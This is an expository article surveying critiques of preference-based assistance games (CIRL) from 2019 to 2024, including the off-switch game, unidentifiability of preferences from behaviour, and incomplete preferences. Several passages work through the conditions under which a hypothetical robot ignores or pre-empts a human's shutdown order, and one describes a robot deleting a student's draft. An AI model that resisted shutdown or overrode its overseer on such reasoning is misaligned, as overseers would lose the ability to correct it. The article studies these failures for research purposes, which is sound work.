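# Critiques of human preferences as the foundation of assistance games, 2019 to 2024

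## What is an assistance game, and what does it assume about preferences?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. The machine succeeds only to the extent that the person gets what they prefer, so it has to learn those preferences by watching, asking or waiting for correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, later made it the centre of a book for general readers. Assistance games belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. They address an old worry in that field, that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it very effectively.

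Between 2019 and 2024, several researchers, including some who had helped build the assistance game model, argued that human preferences are an unsound foundation for it. Most of their objections are to assumptions in the model's definitions.

### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, as when Ann prefers coffee to tea. Writers use the word for a disposition to choose coffee, for liking coffee more, and for a considered judgment that coffee is the better choice overall. These can conflict. If Ann is giving up caffeine, she may choose coffee while judging tea to be better.

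A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose Ann's gives coffee 10, tea 6 and water 0. These numbers rank the drinks and also determine how Ann compares gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. An even chance of coffee or water is therefore worth 5, so Ann should take the tea, which is worth 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's rankings obey certain axioms, including that the person can rank any two options, some utility function represents them in this way. Economists often infer the rankings from what people choose, which they call revealed preference. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same practice throughout machine learning.

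Most tasks involve a series of choices, which are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The action leads with certain probabilities to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a good policy from experience.

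Specifying a reward function is harder than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a textbook example in which a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt. The robot can then earn the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. It has two flaws as a way to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who drinks coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, though this is easy to fix. The more fundamental flaw is that the technique assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas a person with a new robot in the kitchen would explain where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

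### The game, component by component

The assistance game deals with both flaws by making the person and the machine two players with one shared payoff. In 2016 it was called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL); the later term "assistance game" covers a wider class of games. The table gives each part of the definition, using Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a human and a robot making office supplies.

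| Component | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world can be | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| Human's actions | What the human can do | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Robot's actions | What the robot can do | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
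| Reward parameter θ | A fixed quantity that only the human observes | A number from 0 to 1, the weight on paperclips |
| Reward function | The number that both players receive, given the state, the actions and θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| Prior | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ, known to both players | Every θ equally likely |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | Both rounds count in full |

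The human acts first and the robot second. Suppose θ is 0.49, meaning the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she leans well towards staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 in the first round and gains her 4.1 in the second.

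The same sums give the exact point at which she should switch. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each are worth 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. So she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, though on her own she would do so only at exactly one half. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach, even though teaching is not written into her objective.

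Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Demonstrations chosen to inform the robot outperformed those that collected the most reward, on every measure they used. The "human" in the experiment was an algorithm, so the result is about how people should demonstrate a task and doesn't establish how they actually do it.

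Three features of the definition matter for the later criticism. The parameter θ stays fixed during the game. The reward is a single number, so anything the person cares about trades off against anything else at some rate. The human also knows θ. The originators were aware of all this. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game and said that real situations involve many humans and rewards that change. He described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis, and did not claim that building today's systems as solutions to one would make advanced AI safe.

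### From behaviour to preferences

To learn θ, the robot needs a model of how the human's actions depend on it. Assuming that she always picks the best action is too strict, since a single slip would rule out the truth. The common substitute is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

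$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. She chooses at random when β is zero, and the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1 as β grows. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, also infers preferences from choices. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well on that reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes these as three processes that run repeatedly and in parallel. Any problem with inferring preferences from choices therefore applies to RLHF as well as to the Berkeley model.

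### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine would let someone turn it off. Almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to prevent that. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the simplest game in which the question arises. The robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0 to the human, and the action is worth *U*, which she knows and the robot does not.

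Suppose the robot's evidence leaves two possibilities. With probability 0.6 the action is worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a faultless human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

So the robot waits, because the human's decision will give it information about the two possibilities. If it expected to learn nothing more, it could decide using only their average, −2, and lose nothing by it. It would then switch itself off and forgo the good case.

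The robot need not think the action is a bad bet. If the odds are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, acting at once is worth +4, and waiting still beats it at 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the incentive to defer, meaning the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. With a faultless human it comes to

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

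The left-hand term is what waiting gains over switching off, and the right-hand term is what waiting gains over acting. In the first example they are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. In the second they are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither term can be negative, and Δ is zero only when the robot is already sure whether *U* is positive or negative. The reasoning matches a theorem of decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

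This result depends on several assumptions. The robot's payoff must be the human's utility and nothing else, and the robot must assign some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to act if there is any chance that the human will press the off switch by mistake.

The human's decision also has to track *U*. If a coin flip replaced her decision, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. A human who errs often enough also removes the robot's incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They analyzed the case of an imperfect human by assuming a robot with normally distributed beliefs and a Boltzmann-rational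 human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are typically unrealistic, extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The last assumption is that the switch is the robot's only source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in his *Alignment Newsletter* about the game ending as soon as the human has chosen. His review also discusses two objections from outside the group that devised the game. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a wrong belief about the reward may ignore the switch, even though the switch is meant as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that once a robot has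 nothing left to learn, it maximises a fixed average over the rewards it still considers possible.

Shah thinks both objections apply only if the robot's beliefs have gone wrong, since a robot that had learned correctly would know by then that people don't like to be killed. Russell answers that the robot should never give any hypothesis zero probability. Shah grants that this could work in principle but doubts that anyone could compute it. A wider set of hypotheses about θ also helps only if a true θ exists, a limit that neither objection covers.

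A robot that is less sure of a person's preferences than its evidence warrants is also less useful, because it keeps asking when it could be helping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose among.

### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell put the model into ordinary language as three principles for designing machines. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences," which corresponds to the shared reward in the formal game. The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, which corresponds to the hidden θ and the prior over it. The third is that human behaviour is "the ultimate source of information" about those preferences, so the robot has to learn from what the human does.

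Russell chose the word "preferences" because it seemed to him freer of moral overtones than "values". Critics had asked whose values he meant to install and what gave someone like him the right to decide. Gardels reprints the book's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, a column for the magazine *Noema*. Russell says that in everyday speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, but that he meant "value" as economics and AI use it, which is roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". The machine he proposed would learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, and would treat its predictions as uncertain. He did not propose to put anyone's values into it, because getting them slightly wrong could be catastrophic.

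This is a good answer to the charge that a few computer scientists were about to make the rules for everyone. But it also commits him to treating preferences about pizza toppings and human survival as quantities of the same kind, so a moral conviction can differ from a taste only by being assigned a larger number. Tan and colleagues make this objection when they say that preferences leave out the "thick semantic content" of human values.

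### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Approaches to value learning differ in how much of what a person wants the machine must learn. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished two kinds. A narrow learner works out that someone is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that. An ambitious learner learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a series he ran from late 2018, Shah defined the ambitious project as learning from behaviour an explicit utility function for an AI to maximise, so that it could do better for people than they do for themselves. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, calls this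 the "traditional" agenda of AI safety, but many alignment researchers were by then giving it up. To outdo people, a machine has to know which of their actions were mistakes, so it must separate what they value from how well they plan. Nobody had a clear way to do that, and a small error could produce badly wrong values. Shah said that ambitious value learning was probably not what the field should aim for. It had looked unavoidable because of an argument that any superintelligent machine must be a utility maximiser, leaving the utility function as the only thing for people to get right, but Shah rejected that argument too. The assistance-game group could continue because their robot never has to settle on a finished utility function. It keeps a range of candidates and revises their probabilities as the human responds. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists this among the reasons for optimism,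 provided that everything is specified correctly, which it calls "a big if".

### Four preferentist theses

Tan and colleagues gave the whole family of views a name, the preferentist approach, and broke it into four theses.

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
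3. An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with several people when it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

They regard these as a cluster rather than a single theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two. An assistance game with one human needs the third by definition, since the robot's payoff is the human's reward. It also needs the first, though less strictly than the 2016 paper suggests. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve the game that relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. Their human may choose badly, but the game still requires one part of the thesis, that she has a reward function which she knows and the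 robot must learn.

The game needs only the half of the second thesis that concerns machines. The robot maximises an expected sum of rewards, but the mathematics doesn't require every rational agent to do the same. The fourth thesis applies only when the game includes more than one person. Russell is nonetheless drawn to it. When Gardels pressed him on the variety of human values, he replied that a simple utilitarian AI, which would maximise the sum of everybody's utilities, would respect that variety automatically.

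## Can an assistant learn what people prefer by watching what they do?

The robot in an assistance game infers what a person wants from her behaviour, using a model of how she chooses, such as Boltzmann rationality. Its designers usually supply this model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if the robot has to learn the model as well, behaviour alone can't determine what she wants, however much of it the robot sees.

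### Four explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into exactly the policy she follows.

Suppose Ann takes coffee whenever there is coffee, and takes tea over water when there isn't. At least four explanations fit.

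| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a robot that believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Ann | Picks the drink with the highest reward | Coffee 10, tea 6, water 0 | Bring coffee |
| Anti-rational Ann | Picks the drink with the lowest reward | Coffee −10, tea −6, water 0 | Bring water |
| Habitual Ann | Follows a fixed rule: coffee, then tea, then water | Zero for everything | Anything, since no drink is better than another |
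| Self-satisfied Ann | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her choices, mistakes included |

All four predict every choice that Ann will make, so nothing she does can count against any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann even let the robot know her whole policy in advance, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Their general theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs whatever the person does.

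Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully reveal a person's preferences. For example, doubling all the numbers that represent Ann's preferences changes neither her choices nor which drink the robot should bring her. The robot can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments, but more environments don't help if it is unclear whether the person is rational.

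A robot that doesn't know what people prefer can serve them very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it hasn't ruled out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation here. The result answers an obvious objection, which is that most of these explanations are silly and can be dismissed the way scientists dismiss most hypotheses. Scientists always have endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they choose among them by preferring simple ones.

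They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Adding one short instruction to any explanation of Ann's behaviour, to run the planner on the reward, produces her policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Habitual Ann comes very close to that minimum, because she is the policy plus a few characters that set the reward to zero. Self-satisfied Ann also needs only a few extra instructions. Anti-rational Ann is rational Ann with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally long.

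A sensible account of a real person has to include much more, including which of her choices are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for things. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and so does the same person at different times, so the policy doesn't determine these details, and each one makes the account longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the problem.

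Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity isn't enough to identify Ann's preferences. If the sensible account were the shortest, its mirror image would still be almost as short. A robot that gave rational Ann and anti-rational Ann equal weight would value coffee at half of 10 plus half of −10, which is zero. It would value tea and water at zero too, so it would have no reason to bring her anything.

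The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, but they would have to know the sensible account first.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly reasonable, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A machine with suitable normative assumptions could still learn a great deal from behaviour, but its designers would have to provide them.

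### Learning people's biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how an assistant can misread people even when its designers write in known biases by hand. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A robot that knows only about people's weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

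Since nobody has a complete list of biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. To get round the theorem, they assumed that the person plans the same way on similar tasks, and either that the robot already knows the rewards on some tasks or that the person is close to rational. For the near-rational version, they trained a neural network to plan almost perfectly, then adjusted its planning and the estimated rewards together until they fitted the behaviour.

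Shah and colleagues simulated people with programs that moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some programs were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of them also acted with random noise. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the rewards inferred from the programs' behavior.

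| How the robot modelled the demonstrator | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned, with rewards known on some tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a near-rational planner | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% |

The network with neither assumption predicted the demonstrators' moves best, but its inferences about their rewards were almost worthless. The theorem would lead one to expect this result.

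The gains from learning are also less impressive than they look, because every robot in the table used the same approximate neural planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator. It beat the learned planners on all six demonstrators that acted without noise, including the biased ones, but got only 9% on two of the noisy demonstrators. They concluded that using the neural planner reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it, and that for the foreseeable future designers would need to combine data with what they already know about human bias.

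A bias can even help the robot learn what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so the robot can't infer her preference from her path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so the robot learns more from her, provided it knows she is over-optimistic.

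In practice, improving a model of the person can help even if the model remains imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard models as wrong in most applications, but cites experiments in which the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got better. This is encouraging for engineers who can tell which changes make a model better, but the theorem implies that they can't tell this just by checking how well the model predicts behaviour.

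### People who are still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still discovering what she likes, unlike the demonstrators on the grid, who had fixed rewards and knew what they were. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts are unknown at the start. In each round the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. Only the person sees what it pays, so the robot has to learn about the payouts from her requests.

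Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can help under fairly weak conditions. Suppose the person most often asks for the arm with the best record so far. The robot can make sure she occasionally tries every arm, and otherwise pull the one she has requested most. In the long run, they will almost always get the best arm. A robot that assumes she already knows which arm is best and only sometimes makes mistakes won't explore, so if early bad luck turns her away from the best arm, they can get stuck on a worse one permanently.

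They also found that someone who learns badly can be easy to help. A person who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss does poorly alone because she keeps abandoning good arms. But when each payout is either a win or a loss, a robot that understands how she chooses can tell from each request whether the last pull won, so it can match the best possible strategy. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, she won 3.75 more rounds on average with a robot that had the right model of her than she did alone. With a robot that took her for a fallible expert, she won 1.97 fewer than she did alone.

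Treating learners as experts was worse than giving no help for four of the five kinds of learner. But a robot with a simple model, in which everyone usually picks the arm with the best record, helped all four of the learners who had room to improve. All the learners were programs, however, and Chan and colleagues call for research into how people learn. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) later adapted the model to people who dislike risk, by letting the robot observe how much each arm's payouts vary.

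The assistive bandit drops the assumption that the person knows θ, the parameter that determines her rewards. It still assumes that θ exists and doesn't change while she is discovering it. The designer still has to give the robot a roughly correct account of how she learns, which is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Looking for preferences in the mind

Armstrong himself responded by looking for preferences outside behaviour. He and Mindermann had already suggested why this might work, using an example in which Alice plays poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action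 through different reasoning, so anybody who could inspect her reasoning, and who knew what its parts stood for, could tell which she wanted.

Armstrong explains a research agenda built on this idea in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He argues that a person's preferences are found in her mental models, where she labels some outcomes as better than others. If Ann is giving up caffeine and drinks coffee while thinking tea would be better, on this view she prefers tea. He calls such preferences partial because each model covers only a small piece of the world. For example, someone going to a movie may want to bring a person she likes, but this implies very little about what she wants from the rest of her life.

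An AI would collect these partial preferences and combine them into one utility function. By default, it would add up a person's preferences about the world, such as wanting GDP to rise. It would be more cautious in combining preferences about her own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, so that none of them is sacrificed too much. Her preferences about her own preferences could override these defaults.

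Armstrong thinks that contradictions and changes in people's values are easier to deal with than situations people have never considered. For example, if an elected leader starts to act like an authoritarian, a voter might see tyranny to resist, or ordinary politics to put up with until the next election. She may have no preference until she has to think about it. Armstrong therefore wants to avoid futures so strange that people's moral categories stop working.

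Armstrong offers a research plan that depends on working out what the parts of a person's mental models stand for, which was an unsolved problem. The plan also takes the theorem as its starting point. Armstrong chose to locate preferences in mental models and chose the default rules for combining them. These choices are reasonable, but there is no separate record of Ann's true preferences to check the result against.

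### Does resource rationality escape the theorem?

Tan and colleagues favour a different remedy, resource rationality, which explains apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. A robot that used this idea would expect people to make mistakes when they think too briefly, and would give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. If Ann grabs coffee on her way out but chooses tea when she has time to think, the robot would infer that she probably prefers tea.

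Tan and colleagues claim only that this "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Limiting computation is not enough to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures of simplicity that also count running time, and habitual Ann did just as well on those, since following a habit takes no longer than following the policy. Resource rationality rules her out because it also assumes that people have purposes and pursue them about as well as their resources allow. The same assumption rules out anti-rational Ann but not self-satisfied Ann, who is perfectly efficient at getting what she wants, which is to do whatever she does. To exclude her, the robot needs some idea of what people are likely to want.

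Resource rationality is therefore a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need. Tan and colleagues more or less accept this, since they recommend resource rationality partly for its "normative appeal". It has a clear advantage over Boltzmann rationality because it makes predictions about people's mistakes that psychologists can test. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubts about one version, which treats biases as efficient in the environments where humans evolved, because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They think this assumption is certainly false.

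### What a wrong model does to the off switch

A robot's model of the human also affects whether it will let her stop it. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because she blocks its action only when the action is bad. Suppose that she instead makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, so waiting is worth

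$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-20) = 6 - 14e$$

The value of waiting falls below zero once *e* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, and the robot then does better to switch itself off, which is a fairly safe failure. But if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot does best to act without asking once *e* exceeds one third.

The robot must rely on its own estimate of *e*. Suppose that Ann errs 5% of the time but the robot thinks she errs 40% of the time. It values waiting at 3.2, when waiting is really worth 7.4, and so it goes ahead. A robot that believed Ann was anti-rational would treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that the action was good. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a correct model can lead to trouble, since a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

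A perfectly rational person can also be unable to correct a robot. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the human must put a block at the side to build the first shape, while the side and the top are equally good for the second. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats her as if she were working alone, so it expects her to choose the side every time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. If it starts out 25% confident that she wants the first shape, seeing her choose the side raises its confidence only to 40%, so it builds the second. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't raise this figure.

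Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the human's moves as signals. She could have shown that she wanted the second shape by placing a block at the top, so a block at the side means she wants the first. They prove that, in a limited class of games, this reveals what she wants in one step. It improves on the older method, but it doesn't affect Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the robot still starts with an assumption about how the human chooses her moves.

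In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objects that the proofs of deference behind the off-switch result assume the robot ends up with correct beliefs about θ. In his examples, one robot in ten has a programming error that reverses the effect of θ on the reward. A risky action then looks good to the robot whatever θ is, so information from the human about θ doesn't change its decision, and it ignores an order to shut down. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the other 95%. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the order fixes this example, but the robot may still avoid the situation in which the order applies, if it can. Carey concludes that a last-resort switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct.

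Russell again replies that the prior should be broad enough to include the truth. Carey, like Rohin Shah, doubts that anyone could compute with such a prior, and adds that the approximations a real robot used instead could introduce new errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises another difficulty, because a prior that covers every way Ann might reason has to include an anti-rational Ann. She and rational Ann always make the same choices, so no observation can change the odds between them. Designers can avoid this only by ruling out some accounts of human reasoning in advance, and if they rule out the true one, they face Carey's problem again.

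## Can a utility function represent what a person values?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, but they still assumed that the person has one. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt that people do. A utility function ranks every pair of options, but people sometimes have no ranking between two of them.

### The small-improvement argument

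Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has worked on this objection for more than twenty years. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) describes someone choosing between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, where neither is better overall. If the legal career paid $1,000 more, it would be better than it was, but it doesn't seem to follow that it would be better than the philosophical one.

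No utility function can represent these judgments. If the person prefers neither the legal career nor the philosophical one, a utility function must give both the same number, say 10. It must give the better-paid legal career a higher number, say 10.1, because she prefers it to the original legal career. But 10.1 is also higher than the philosophical career's 10, which implies that she prefers the better-paid legal career to the philosophical one, and she doesn't. Giving the two original careers different numbers doesn't help, because that would imply that she prefers one of them to the other.

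The extra money shows that this isn't an ordinary tie. If she were indifferent between two identical jobs, one more dollar would settle the matter. Tan and colleagues call a pair like A and B a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so they violate an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that a person can rank any two options.

Decision theorists have long known about the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. It also arises in everyday decisions. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, a transcript of a talk, gives the example of choosing between bran cereal and a chocolate doughnut for breakfast.

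### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One reply is that one of the careers is better, or they are exactly equal, and the person can't tell. If so, assistance games could handle the case, since a robot can help someone who is still discovering what she likes.

Chang answers with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to discover. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. She has tasted the drinks and is the authority on what tastes better to her. A colleague objected that the taster's memory of the coffee might fade while she drank the tea, so Chang offered a second example of two dresses seen side by side.

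This is convincing about drinks, but people have less authority over which career would be better for them. Chang has a more general argument for such cases. The legal career is better than the philosophical one if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then turn a worse career into a better one, which contradicts the supposition, so the careers are not equal at that salary either.

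The argument resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald, and some philosophers think it is the same puzzle. John Broome holds that "better than" is vague, so it can be indeterminate whether one career is better than another. Other philosophers conclude that the careers can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

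An assistance game fits only the first explanation, ignorance. If "better" is vague, no fact determines which ranking is the person's own. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, any complete ranking of them is inaccurate.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that preferences can be complete even when two options are on a par, which he takes to mean that it is reasonable to prefer either one. Ann could therefore prefer law, and have a utility function, while recognising that she could just as reasonably have preferred philosophy. Her utility function would then represent her preferences but not her values, which allow either ranking. Whether people's preferences are complete is an empirical question, and Tan and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 that found incomplete ones.

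### Uncertainty over which function, and over whether there is one

A robot in an assistance game is uncertain about θ, the parameter that fixes the human's reward. This uncertainty is different from gaps in the human's preferences. Suppose the robot thinks Ann, the human, is equally likely to have either of two utility functions. Under either function, Ann can compare every pair of options, so the robot is unsure what her preferences are but still assumes they have no gaps.

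| | Law | Philosophy | Law plus $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible function | 12 | 8 | 12.1 |
| Second possible function | 8 | 12 | 8.1 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |

The robot maximises the average, so it chooses law plus $1,000 over philosophy, although Ann has no such preference. Adding more candidate utility functions to the table doesn't help, because their average is also a utility function and so ranks every option. The robot can be uncertain about which utility function Ann has, but not about whether she has one.

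Asking Ann doesn't fix this either. The robot treats her answer as evidence about an existing ranking, but if she has a gap between the options, no such ranking exists. The off-switch result has the same weakness. The robot waits because Ann knows whether she values its action more or less than switching the robot off. If she has a gap between those two outcomes, she has no such knowledge, and a robot that takes her permission as proof that the action is good has learned something false.

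Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, also objects that assistance games assume a utility function exists, and calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". He cites Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and says it shows the assumption is false. That conclusion is premature, since philosophers still dispute whether any values are incommensurable. Chang's argument supports the objection better because readers can check each step against their own judgments.

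Chang also applied her argument to AI in a talk at Oxford on 13 February 2025, which Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She argued that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. A machine may predict the commitment, but the reason doesn't exist until she makes it. If Chang is right, Russell's proposal that a machine predict which life each person would prefer isn't enough.

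Russell spoke about assistance games at Oxford two weeks later, and the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* listing names Chang as a speaker and host. In *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports no exchange between them, but he does report that Russell asked whose preferences should count, how to weigh those of future generations, and whether to respect preferences that others have manipulated. These questions arise only if people have preferences to weigh.

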